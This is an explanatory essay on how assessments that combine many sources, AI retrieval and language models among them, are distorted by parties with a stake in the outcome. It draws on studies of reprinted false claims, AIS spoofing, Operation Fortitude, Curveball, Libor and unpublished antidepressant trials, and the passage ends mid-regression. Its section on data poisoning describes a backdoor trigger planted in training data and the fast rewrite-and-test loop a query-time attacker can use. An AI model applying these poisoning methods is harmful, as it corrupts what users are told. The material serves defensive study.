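# How robust AI assessments built from many sources are to data from parties with a stake in the conclusion

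## How assessments combine sources, and how an interested source can mislead them

A multi-source assessment is a conclusion, estimate or rating that a person or program derives from the reports of several sources. AI systems now do much of this work by merging sensor readings, averaging customer ratings, learning from text on millions of websites and answering questions from pages they fetch. Combining reports usually helps because sources make different mistakes, so one report can correct another. It helps less when some sources are interested contributors, meaning that they gain if the assessment reaches a particular conclusion. Examples are a tanker owner under sanctions, a shop whose sales depend on its star rating, and a government that wants chatbots to repeat its account of a war. The damage such a contributor can do depends partly on how the system combines reports and partly on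 what the contributor can do to them.

### Three assessments

Most large ships carry a transmitter for the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts their identity and position. Radar satellites can detect ships whether or not they broadcast, even at night and through cloud. In *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022) combined the two sources for 24 radar images of fishing grounds in the Indian and Pacific Oceans. Because a ship's nearest broadcast could be hours before or after the image, they used past ship movements to work out where each broadcasting ship had probably been when the satellite passed. The radar showed 493 vessels, of which 391 matched a broadcast and 102 did not. But the radar also missed about a quarter of the broadcasting ships, nearly all of them small, so it must have missed some silent ships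 as well. After allowing for those, they estimated that the Indian Ocean region had 172 silent vessels, give or take 30. More recent systems add further sources. Sharma's *DarkVesselNet* (2026), for example, combines radar, optical images and AIS tracks to estimate the probability that a given ship is hiding.

Crowdsourced ratings are simpler, since a star rating is often a plain average in which every review counts equally. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) show the weakness of equal weighting in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*. When they searched for the height of Mount Everest, the most common figure was 29,035 feet, while the one they took as correct, 29,029, was in the minority. Truth discovery algorithms estimate the facts and each source's reliability together. They give more weight to sources whose claims often match the estimated facts, and they favor claims whose sources have more weight.

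The third case is a language model that answers from documents fetched for the question, known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model reads five or ten pages and produces an answer without an explicit formula for weighting them, so each page's weight is only implicit in the answer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed origin changes how much weight a piece of evidence gets, even when nothing in the text authenticates the claim. Companies now practise generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing web content so that AI search systems retrieve, cite and repeat it.

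### What a report is worth

There is a standard answer to how much a report should move an assessment, and it works for all three cases, at least in principle. The likelihood ratio of a report is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form when one writes probabilities as odds:

odds after the reports = odds before × ratio of report 1 × ratio of report 2 × …

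Suppose there is a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that a certain tanker loaded oil at a sanctioned port. A harbour worker then reports seeing the ship there. Workers like this one make such a report 80% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, so the report multiplies the odds by 4, to 4 to 9, or about 31%. Two more witnesses who looked independently, and whose reports each also multiply the odds by 4, bring them to 64 to 9, or about 88%.

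If the second and third reports are copies of the first, then once the first existed, they would have appeared whether or not the ship was there. Each copy therefore has a ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 31%. A system that treats the copies as independent reports will still calculate 88%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only when the reports are independent given whether the claim is true, and the arithmetic includes no check for this.

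An interested source fails in a different way. Suppose a rival shipping company would accuse the tanker 90% of the time even if the accusation were false. It cannot accuse more than 100% of the time when the accusation is true, so the ratio of the two probabilities is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and the accusation raises the probability that it is true from 10% to at most about 11%. Even ten such rivals, each acting independently, would raise it only to about 24%. The company's accusations may often be true, but they carry little information because it would probably have made them even if they were false. Its silence would be more informative. If it accuses 99% of the time when the charge is true, a failure to accuse cuts the probability from 10% to about 1%.

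Most real evidence is probably neither fully independent nor exactly copied. For numerical estimates whose errors are normally distributed with equal variance and correlation ρ, *k* sources are worth *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of sources is worth more than two. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives equivalent figures for yes-or-no reports that are right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.70 if the correlation is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and exactly one if they are copies. The common advice to count each source once is therefore about right for sources that only repeat themselves, but too strict for sources that make a fresh observation for each report.

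In practice, the system has to estimate these ratios, usually from the reports themselves, and an interested contributor can influence the estimates as well as the reports.

### Four things a contributor can do

A contributor can *fabricate* data by reporting something that never happened. Fake reviews are one example, and the FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency) prohibits buying and selling them in its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*. Another is a ship-tracking record from the Automatic Identification System (AIS) for a voyage that no ship made. Fabrication leaves a false item that a checker can compare with a record the fabricator does not control. In Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, investigators used photographs of port visits to match identification numbers to warships,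 then used satellite images to confirm that suspect tracks were false.

An interested source can *alter genuine material*, leaving most of it accurate. The tanker Skipper, for example, was a real ship broadcasting false coordinates on real equipment. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) reports that a radar satellite passed over the broadcast position in the Persian Gulf on July 6, 2025 and detected no vessel there, though a ship 333 metres long should have shown up clearly. The track also had a shape that no real ship's movement would produce. A checker can therefore look for a mismatch with the original, if anyone kept it or can observe it, and for inconsistencies between the true and false parts. A careful forger can remove the inconsistencies but can't control the mismatch as long as an outside record exists.

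An interested source can repeat its claim under several names. Security researchers call the creation of many identities by one participant a Sybil attack. Each report may be true, but together they mislead by seeming to come from separate witnesses. This can work very well on language models. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed models false claims about invented people, either in one news report or in three identical reprints from different invented outlets. With the reprints, the share of false claims accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2, a small model, and from 21% to 90% for phi4, a somewhat larger one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant. When all three copies came from a single outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims and phi4 accepted 62%, so the different names mattered as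 well as the repetition.

When a claim is repeated, a checker can only look for similarity between the reports, which is a poor sign of manipulation. Honest newspapers often reprint agency stories. Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% of 200,000 news articles to a near-copy at another outlet, and most of the linked pairs they labelled came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. Their text-matching detector caught 92% of reprints with light edits, but none of the 200 articles that each of three language models had reworded. More generally, Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no method can always tell copying from independent confirmation from the reports alone, since either can produce the same set of reports. Mistaking copies for independent reports does more harm as the number of copies grows. Bara had language-model agents draw reports from a single underlying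 source and combined them as if they were independent. The resulting ranges contained the true value 94% of the time with one report and 26% of the time with 32. Collusion is even harder to detect, because outlets that agree on a false story and write it up separately leave no copied text to find.

A contributor can *withhold* information by reporting only true items and leaving out the ones that hurt its case. The FTC (2022) finalised a $4.2 million settlement with the clothing retailer Fashion Nova, which it accused of suppressing reviews with fewer than four stars out of five. According to The Fashion Law's *Fashion Nova Reaches $4.2 Million Settlement Over “Misleading” Reviews*, the FTC alleged that the company let four- and five-star reviews post automatically and left hundreds of thousands of lower ones unpublished. If 600 customers give five stars and 400 give one, this kind of filter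 raises the average from 3.4 to 5.0. Someone who checked each published review would find nothing wrong, because all of them are genuine.

A source that withholds data leaves a gap rather than a false item, and only someone who knows what should have been there can notice it. Even a gap that is noticed may have an innocent cause. *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems* (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018) lists three causes of missing AIS signals, which are too many ships on the channel, poor equipment, and a crew that switched the transmitter off. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes most unseen fishing activity in that region to technical problems such as thin satellite coverage, and 11 to 16% to deliberate switching-off. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle and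 colleagues, 2022) estimated that disabling hides up to 6% of vessel activity across commercial fisheries worldwide, or more than 4.9 million hours. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) found a far larger share missing from public tracking, 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels, but many ships have no duty to broadcast, so most of these absences cannot be counted as concealment. A separate body of theory addresses what a recipient should conclude from silence.

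Determined contributors combine these methods. *We tracked a ship in North Korea's shadow fleet* (Hastings, Hasani and Goh, 2026) follows a tanker called New Konk, which adopted another ship's identification number in 2020 and had its red deck painted green later that year. In April 2023 it stopped transmitting in the East China Sea. Ten days later its signal placed it off southern China, but satellite images showed that it had not moved.

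### Error, bias, corruption and strategy

A report can be wrong without anyone having manipulated it, and a defence against one cause of error may be useless against another. For example, a system might average ten sources' estimates of a quantity whose true value is 100.

With random error, each source is off by about 10 in either direction, independently of the others. These errors mostly cancel, so the average is off by about 3, and adding more sources reduces the error further. The typos, missing records and outdated figures that Li and colleagues describe are often random errors, though an outdated figure that everybody copies is not.

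A fixed bias shifts every source by the same amount, perhaps because all use the same badly calibrated instrument. If the true value is 100 and every source reads 10 too high, the average is 110 no matter how many sources there are. But someone who learns the size of the bias can subtract it.

Arbitrary corruption means that a source may report anything. If nine sources report 100 and a tenth reports 1,100, the average rises from 100 to 200. The great strength of a method that guards against arbitrary corruption is that it assumes nothing about what the corrupted sources want, but it must assume a limit on how many there are.

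A strategic contributor wants a particular result and chooses its report based on how the system will combine the reports. To bring the average to 110, it reports 200. If the operator starts discarding reports above 150, it reports 149, and the average still rises to almost 105. Subtracting the contributor's past bias would also fail, because the contributor would exaggerate more to offset the correction.

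*Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) places strategic noise between random and adversarial noise. One of its examples is the fashion chain Zara, which predicted demand at each store partly from what the store's manager reported. Popular items were scarce, and there is ample evidence that many managers manipulated the quantities they requested. Unlike an attacker in the adversarial model, they did not want to wreck the forecast. This is grounds for some optimism, because a contributor with a definite aim may have no reason to lie under a well-chosen rule. Under a strategyproof rule, no contributor can gain by misreporting.

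Protection against worst-case distortion does not automatically cover strategic distortion. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) calls the two fundamentally different and leaves open whether results for one carry over to the other. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, models adopt a source's error more often when it matches a wrong answer the model already rates as plausible. A test that feeds a model arbitrary wrong values will therefore miss the errors an interested source would pick. Real systems face several of these problems at once. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) studies people who choose what data to report to get a more favourable rule, for instance in loan scoring, and then adds random noise to the learning. The noise stops the learner from sharply distinguishing similar reports, which makes the strategic problem harder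 to analyse.

### Training data and evidence consulted later

An interested contributor can influence an AI system either while it learns or when it looks something up to answer a question. Both are usually called data poisoning, which broadly means placing false or altered material in the data a system learns from or consults. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, use the term only for attacks on training, including fine-tuning, the later round of training on narrower data. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, starts from the same definition but notes that systems which keep drawing on web indices and databases can be poisoned for as long as they are in use. Hershkovitz also treats link farms and partisan editing campaigns on Wikipedia as older forms of data poisoning.

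A training-time attack changes the model itself. In some early attacks on language models, the attacker inserted the letters "cf" into some training texts and changed their labels. The trained model then misclassified texts containing "cf" but classified other texts normally, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. When such a model gives a wrong answer, there is no suspicious document to point to, and removing the bad data from the collection does not remove its effect from the model.

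A query-time attack changes the text a model is given without changing the model itself. The bad page affects only the questions for which the system fetches it, and an operator who keeps a log can find the page and block it, which keeps it out of the next answer. These limits help the defender, but the attacker gets quick feedback. Someone who publishes a page can ask the chatbot a question, check whether the page appears in the answer, and rewrite it the same afternoon. An attacker who targets a training corpus may wait months to learn whether the attack had any effect. The two kinds of attack overlap in systems that keep learning from the news, where a report can serve first as evidence and later as training material.

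An interested source can also withhold material, either by never putting a page online or by keeping a record out of the corpus. Researchers have studied this much less than the insertion of bad material. Fendley and colleagues found that almost all work on poisoning language models concerns insertion or substitution, and they describe deletion, whether of part of an item or all of it, as understudied.

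## Four historical cases of assessments shaped by interested sources

People combined reports from interested sources long before software did, and four cases are unusually well documented. In 1944 a German army staff counted the Allied divisions in Britain. Before the Iraq war, US intelligence agencies judged whether Iraq had biological weapons. A bankers' association averaged the interest rates that banks reported, and doctors learned from medical journals how well antidepressants work. In each case, records that the interested source did not control later came to light, so the assessment can be compared with something closer to the truth.

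### Operation Fortitude

Operation Fortitude was a deception meant to make German commanders keep as many troops as possible away from Normandy, where the Allies landed on 6 June 1944. Its northern half suggested that the Allies would invade Norway. Its southern half suggested that they would invade the Pas de Calais, the French coast closest to England, and that any landing in Normandy would be a diversion. To support the Calais story, the planners invented a second army in south-east England, large enough to cross to Calais after the first had landed.

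German intelligence could learn about troops in Britain from its agents there, from intercepted radio traffic and from aerial photographs. The Allies supplied false material to all three. Radio operators imitated the traffic of divisions that did not exist, and crews set out dummy landing craft for German aircraft to photograph. The Germans trusted their agents, who were double agents under British control. The most famous was Juan Pujol, known to the British as Garbo, who claimed to run a network of informants but had made them all up. One of these invented informants, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Dummy landing craft*, was a former seaman in Swansea with sub-agents of his own in Exeter and Harwich. Pujol sent 500 wireless messages to Madrid between 1 January and 6 June 1944, about three a day. The messages went on to the German high command and to Foreign Armies West, the staff that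 estimated Allied strength.

The deception combined fabrication with omission and true information. The encyclopedia article *Operation Quicksilver (WWII)* describes how agents reported a largely fictional force in the south-east and few troops in the south-west, where many of the real invasion units were waiting. An early plan gave the imaginary Calais assault ten divisions, of which six were fictional and the rest belonged to two real corps. But both corps were going to land in Normandy, and once they had, the Germans would know that they were not waiting to cross to Calais. As much as half of the Allied bombing effort before the invasion also served the deception, though the raids were on real military targets. A German officer who accurately reported those raids still helped to mislead his superiors about where the landing would come.

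Osprey Publishing's *Allied Deception Prior to D Day* gives the last German estimate before the landing, dated 31 May. Foreign Armies West counted 79 Allied divisions in the United Kingdom: 56 infantry, 15 armoured and 8 airborne. The true figure was about 38: 28 infantry, 6 armoured and 4 airborne. The German analysts had not located six of the 79 and presumed that they were in southern England. Fortitude may not account for all 41 surplus divisions. The true number was changing as American and Canadian divisions arrived, and a staff that fears a surprise may overcount even without being deceived. But an estimate of more than twice the real strength made it seem that the Allies had enough divisions for a second invasion, which was what they needed the Germans to believe.

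Foreign Armies West checked its channels against one another. An agent's report of a division near Dover was more credible to them if the radio traffic and the photographs agreed with it. This is a sensible test when the channels can fail separately, but the same Allied staff planned what all of them would show, so their agreement did not show that the reports were true. To catch the deception, the Germans needed a source outside Allied control, such as an agent whom the British had missed or regular flights over the southern ports, and by 1944 they had very little of either. The Allies had better feedback because their codebreakers were reading German messages. The planners could find out which parts of the story the Germans believed and send more of the same.

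### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence, in a joint assessment known as a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had biological weapons. In the late 1990s they had stated only that it could have them. Their view changed mainly because of the testimony of one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who described factories on wheels that made biological agents. The National Security Archive, citing CBS News, identifies him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, who arrived at a German refugee centre in 1999. In 2005 the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reported that a US presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction had called the agencies' reliance on him the "primary reason" for their misjudgement of Iraq's biological weapons programme.

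Curveball wanted to stay in Germany, and the CIA later supposed that he had lied to win permanent asylum. In December 2002, before the war, a CIA officer wrote to colleagues that he had been more forthcoming while he needed help with resettlement and less helpful once he had it.

German intelligence questioned Curveball and passed the results to the human-intelligence branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which distributed almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Three other people supplied one report each on mobile facilities. Roughly 97% of the human reporting on the subject therefore came from one man, but the Estimate attributed its judgement to multiple sources, and its readers could not tell how much of the reporting was his. Some CIA officials did not realise it either. In the autumn of 2002, a German representative told the head of the CIA division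 that dealt with the German service that Curveball might be a fabricator. By his own account, the division head thought this mattered little because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence.

The three single reports provided little corroboration. One source described transportable facilities in June 2001 but retracted the claim in October 2003. Another came to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown, and reported that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories. The CIA and a foreign service soon judged him a fabricator, and the DIA issued a warning notice in May 2002. But it neither withdrew his report nor attached the notice to it, so analysts who came across the report had to remember the notice and recognise that it concerned the same source. By July analysts were using the report again. It went into the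 October Estimate and then into Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended both meetings at which officials checked the speech, on 2 and 3 February, but did not realise that one passage came from the source covered by the notice.

The first check should have been an investigation of Curveball himself. The DIA's human-intelligence branch saw its role as passing reports along and left the investigation to the analysts, who could judge only whether his story was plausible. The German service refused to let the CIA question him, saying he would not speak to Americans. An American who met him for a medical test in May 2000 reported that Curveball had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had told US officials that he spoke none.

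A CIA memorandum of December 2002 lists the reasons for believing Curveball. His account was detailed and technical. Intelligence confirmed that buildings he described existed. UN inspectors had found Iraqi documents that discussed mobile fermentation. American contractors had built his design, and it worked. A second émigré had described munitions filled from a mobile facility. All but the last of these would also be expected from a trained engineer who had worked in the right places and was lying, so their likelihood ratio is not far above 1. A CIA officer made nearly the same point at a meeting the day before the memorandum. She argued that the supporting evidence showed only that he had been to the sites, and that he could have taken some of the rest from published material. An analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and confirmed by another source,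 and the analyst's view prevailed.

There was also direct evidence against him. Satellite images of one site showed a wall across the route his trailers supposedly took. Two foreign services pointed this out in 2001. Analysts set it aside, speculating that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool satellites. When images of another site showed no mobile equipment, they concluded that Iraq was hiding it. Their suspicion was not foolish, since Iraq had deceived inspectors before 1995 and the agencies had underestimated its weapons in 1991. But if analysts treat even a failure to find the trucks as evidence that Iraq is hiding them, no search can lower their estimate.

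After the invasion, American investigators could interview his former supervisors, who said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme had started there. He had also described an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed that he was outside Iraq at the time. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. In May the agencies withdrew all his reports. The Iraq Survey Group, which looked for the weapons, found no evidence of any mobile production plants and concluded that two trailers captured in 2003 were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

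It is less clear how much of the distortion came from Curveball himself. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, five German intelligence officials said that they had warned the Americans, and that he never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them. This is hard to reconcile with his story that the accident happened during a production run. The Germans also had a reputation to protect by then, and their service had agreed in December 2002 to public use of his information. But if they are even partly right, some of the certainty was added as the reports were passed on. The CIA found no link between the exile group and Curveball, and judged that the group's sources had a negligible effect on the overall assessments.

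### Libor

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or Libor, was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Every working day, each bank on a panel reported the rate at which it could borrow just before 11 a.m., and the British Bankers' Association published an average. Loans, mortgages and derivatives worldwide were tied to that average. The panel banks also held derivatives whose payments depended on Libor, so they had a financial stake in the rate they helped set.

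The designers had thought about false reports. According to the *Final Notice* (2012), the penalty notice issued to Barclays by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, the panel for US dollars had 16 banks until February 2011. The calculation was a trimmed mean, which discarded the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the other eight. A bank could still affect the result with a submission that was discarded, because that submission could change which others were averaged.

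Suppose the 16 submissions run from 3.00% to 3.15% in steps of 0.01. The middle eight run from 3.04% to 3.11% and average 3.075%. Now the bank with the lowest rate submits 3.20% instead of 3.00%. The calculation discards the 3.20% as one of the four highest, but it also discards 3.04%, which is now one of the four lowest, and includes 3.12%, which is no longer one of the four highest. The middle eight now run from 3.05% to 3.12% and average 3.085%. If the four lowest banks all submit 3.20%, the middle eight run from 3.08% to 3.15% and average 3.115%, even though the calculation discards all four false figures.

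Trimming does limit the damage from absurd figures. Had the lowest bank submitted 10.00, the trimmed mean would still have been 3.085, while a plain average of all 16 would have jumped from 3.075 to about 3.51. Against a modest lie it helps much less. With the submission of 3.20, the plain average rises by 0.0125 and the trimmed mean by 0.01. A bank's power also depends on where its honest figure lies. The bank at 3.15 cannot raise the result at all by submitting more, and a bank at 3.08 can raise it by only 0.005. (How many dishonest sources medians and trimmed means can withstand in general is a question for a later section.)

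Traders at Barclays knew that a discarded submission could still affect the average, and some wrote that they wanted the bank to be "kicked out" of it. The FSA counted at least 173 requests to Barclays' own submitters for particular dollar Libor submissions between January 2005 and May 2009, along with 58 for Euribor, the equivalent rate for the euro, and 26 for yen Libor. In March 2006 one trader asked for a very low three-month rate because his desk had about $80 billion of contracts that would be settled by it. A change of one basis point, or a hundredth of a percentage point, is worth about $2 million on that amount over three months. On the day of the submission, the submitter told another trader that he was going for 90 although he should be posting 91.

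To see whether the requests had any effect, the FSA compared 111 of the dollar requests with how Barclays' submission had changed since the day before and how its position among the panel banks had changed. About 70% of the submissions fitted the request, 14% went against it and 16% were unclear. For 42 Euribor requests, 86% fitted. Some of these matches are bound to be luck, but the split would probably have been closer to even if the submitters had ignored the traders. The traders also tried to influence other banks' submissions. They made at least 63 requests to outside traders, 56 of them about Euribor, and passed on requests that outsiders made to them.

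During the financial crisis, Barclays had another reason to understate its rates. Journalists read a high submission as a sign that a bank was struggling to borrow, so managers told the submitters to lower theirs. Barclays believed that the other banks on the panel were submitting rates that were too low. All of them had the same reason to look healthy, and trimming can't correct a bias that every bank shares.

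The checks on submissions were weak. Thomson Reuters, which calculated Libor, looked for gross errors, a check that would not catch a change of one basis point. Anyone with a data subscription could see each bank's submission, but not what the bank would have submitted if it had no trading position. Barclays had no specific controls on its submissions until December 2009, and its compliance department failed to deal effectively with three internal warnings in 2007 and 2008. The regulator, the FSA, later reviewed its own conduct and found that it had taken too narrow a view, partly because contributing to Libor was not a regulated activity. Barclays had telephoned the FSA in March and April 2008 with what turned out to be some of the clearest indications of false submissions, but nobody put the signs together. In June 2012 the FSA fined Barclays £59.5 million. The US derivatives regulator,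 the CFTC (2012), ordered it to pay $200 million for attempted manipulation and false reporting.

These findings show that people tried to move the rate, but not how far it moved. In *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012) estimated how far it could have moved. They took the real submissions for three-month rates on 1,895 days between January 2005 and June 2012, replaced the lowest submission with a copy of the highest, and recalculated the rate. Then they did the same with the two and three lowest. The table gives the average change in basis points.

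| Rate | Banks on the panel, June 2012 | One bank | Three banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar Libor | 7 | 1.13 | 3.47 |
| US dollar Libor | 18 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| Euribor | 43 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that the lying bank is the one that could move the rate most. Even so, 0.45 basis points on the $80 billion position would have been worth about $900,000. The rate was much harder to move when panels were larger and when honest submissions were closer together. Three colluding banks could move the dollar rate by 0.16 basis points on average before July 2007, and by 2.15 afterwards, when honest submissions were much further apart. The rate was therefore easiest to manipulate in the crisis, when people most wanted an accurate figure. Using a median would have cut the effect by about a third. It would have made no difference in the worked example,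 where the median also goes from 3.075 to 3.085 and then to 3.115, but the submissions there are evenly spaced, and real ones probably cluster more in the middle.

More than three banks may also have colluded. In the University of Amsterdam's *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017), researchers argue that entire groups of the major banks could have colluded, which was generally thought impossible, and that Libor and Euribor remained open to such collusion even after the reforms.

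The criminal cases over Libor and Euribor depended on what makes a submission false. Courts convicted Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader, in 2015 and Carlo Palombo, formerly of Barclays, in 2019, both for conspiracy to defraud. The UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions on 23 July 2025. 5SAH's *Supreme Court Judgment & Central Legal Errors* (2025) explains that the trial judges had told the juries that, as a matter of law, a submission that took account of trading interests could not be a genuine or honest assessment. The Supreme Court held that this was a question of fact for the jury. According to Mondaq's *UK Supreme Court quashes Libor and Euribor convictions*, the court also refused to rule that a bank had to report the single cheapest rate at which it could borrow rather than choose from a range. LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions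 for jury misdirection* (2025) reports that the Serious Fraud Office will not seek a retrial. The office's investigation had produced nine convictions in all, and Mishcon de Reya's *Criminal proceedings/matters concluded* (2025) reports that five further cases may be unsafe.

The ruling does not establish that the submissions were honest, and it does not change the regulators' findings about Barclays. But it does highlight a difficulty, which is that Libor submissions were judgements, and on most days a bank could have defended several figures. One Barclays submitter told the FSA that he had moved his figures by a basis point or two to help the traders, but still thought the bank could have borrowed at those rates. A source that always picks the most convenient figure from a range of honest estimates can shift the average without reporting anything provably false.

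### Antidepressant trials

Drug companies pay for most of the trials that test whether their drugs work, and they sell more of a drug if the published results are good. Doctors and review articles combine those results, sometimes informally and sometimes in a meta-analysis, which is a weighted average across trials. A company can raise the average by not publishing disappointing trials.

Usually nobody outside the company knows which results it has left unpublished. For new drugs in the United States, however, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application, specify in advance how it will measure success, and later submit the results. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials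 of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles. They found the following.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive against the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The journals reported 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 51% of all 74 trials positive. In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the measure of success the company had chosen beforehand showed no significant benefit. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one.

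Turner and colleagues then calculated how this changed the apparent strength of the drugs. They measured effect size as the difference between the average improvement on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The FDA's data for all the trials gave 0.31 and the journal articles gave 0.41, an increase of 32%. For single drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. The FDA's data for only the published trials gave 0.37, so the missing trials account for roughly 0.06 of the inflation and the way the published ones were written up accounts for roughly 0.04.

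Each of the 12 drugs did work better than placebo, but by less than the journals suggested. The companies may not have been to blame for every gap in the published record, because Turner and colleagues could not tell whether sponsors and authors had failed to submit the negative trials or journals had rejected them. Editors who reject null results as uninteresting can create the same gap as a company that hides them, and the meta-analysis is just as wrong.

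Doctors relied on peer review, which could not have caught this because a referee reads the submitted article and has no list of the articles that were never submitted. The FDA's own reviews were already a better check, but few doctors would have consulted them. For the eight older drugs, Turner's team got paper copies of the reviews from colleagues who had obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act.

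From 2005 the leading medical journals required companies to register trials in advance as a condition of publication, and a 2007 US law made public registration compulsory for many trials. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the 2008 analysis for four newer drugs, with 30 trials and 13,747 patients. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published with their disappointing results intact, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The 11% is based on the 2022 paper's count of 4 of 37 older trials; the 2008 article counted 3 of 36.) Six remained unpublished. The last two were published only in a single article, which pooled their results, used a different method for patients who had dropped out, and reported a significant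 benefit.

The inflation of the effect size fell by half, from 0.10 to 0.05. It vanished when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but those doses had done well in trials, so there was less to hide. The improvement was uneven. Every trial of the two drugs approved in 2013 was reported openly, while five of the six unpublished trials were of one drug, vilazodone, whose effect size was 0.16 in the FDA's data and 0.28 in the journals. With only four drugs, it is hard to tell how much of the change the new rules caused. Enforcement has been weak, and by the time of the follow-up the US government had left more than $5 billion in possible fines uncollected.

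### What case histories cannot show

We know about these four cases because evidence came out that usually stays hidden. The Allies won the war and could then safely tell the story. American investigators could visit the site Curveball had described and check when he had travelled. The Barclays traders put their requests in emails, and the FDA had kept a list. We can't tell from such cases how many other interested sources got what they wanted and were never found out.

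Deceptions that analysts catch early are also missing, because they have few consequences and few people write about them. The Iraq case is a partial example. The DIA took only about three months to declare the exile group's source a fabricator, and we would probably never have heard of him if his report had then stayed out of use. A collection of famous failures therefore leaves out both the deceptions that worked completely and the ones that did not work at all. It can show that a particular check can fail, and how, but we can't calculate a failure rate from it because nobody knows how many assessments of the same kind went right.

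Searching the data for signs of manipulation has not worked well as a way to find the hidden cases. Eisl and colleagues found that honest banks moved up and down the ranking so much from one day to the next that it was virtually impossible to prove manipulation from the submissions alone. Investigators built their cases on messages and telephone calls instead. Numerous statistical tests exist for selective reporting in medical trials, but Turner and colleagues noted in 2008 that none was known to reliably detect it or rule it out.

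It is also hard to say how much difference the interested source made. German commanders had reasons of their own to expect a landing at Calais, where the crossing is shortest. American analysts already suspected Iraq before they had heard of Curveball. The antidepressant study is the exception, because it started from a complete list of trials rather than a scandal. It found that 33 of 36 unfavourable trials went unpublished or were published as positive. This is a true rate, but only for the trials that companies used to win approval for 12 drugs.

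## Checking official and self-reported data against satellites

Turner and colleagues could measure the distortion in the antidepressant literature because the FDA held a list that the drug companies could not edit. Most official statistics have no such list, but satellites record things that give off light or reflect radar, whether or not the party making claims about them cooperates. Researchers have used satellites on a large scale to check governments' figures for national income and ships' broadcasts of their own positions.

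### National income and night-time lights

Governments usually calculate their own country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces, and they look better when it grows quickly. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, asked whether autocracies exaggerate GDP growth more than democracies do, since fewer people in autocracies can object. As an extreme example of the pressure on statisticians, Martinez mentions that the Soviet government executed the organisers of its 1937 census because it disliked their findings.

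The test compares each country's reported GDP with its brightness at night. Suppose a country's lights grow by *b* × *g* per cent, plus some noise, when its true income grows by *g* per cent. An honest government reports *g*, so reported growth is about 1/*b* times the growth in lights. This ratio is the elasticity of GDP with respect to lights. A government that exaggerates its growth by a fraction *s* reports (1 + *s*)*g*, which raises the elasticity to (1 + *s*)/*b*. The satellite's sensor works the same way over dictatorships and democracies. If *b* is also the same, any difference in elasticity must come from the reporting.

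In simplified form, with autocracy equal to 1 for autocracies and 0 for democracies, the regression is:

log GDP = country constant + year constant + α × autocracy + β × log lights + γ × (autocracy × log lights) + error

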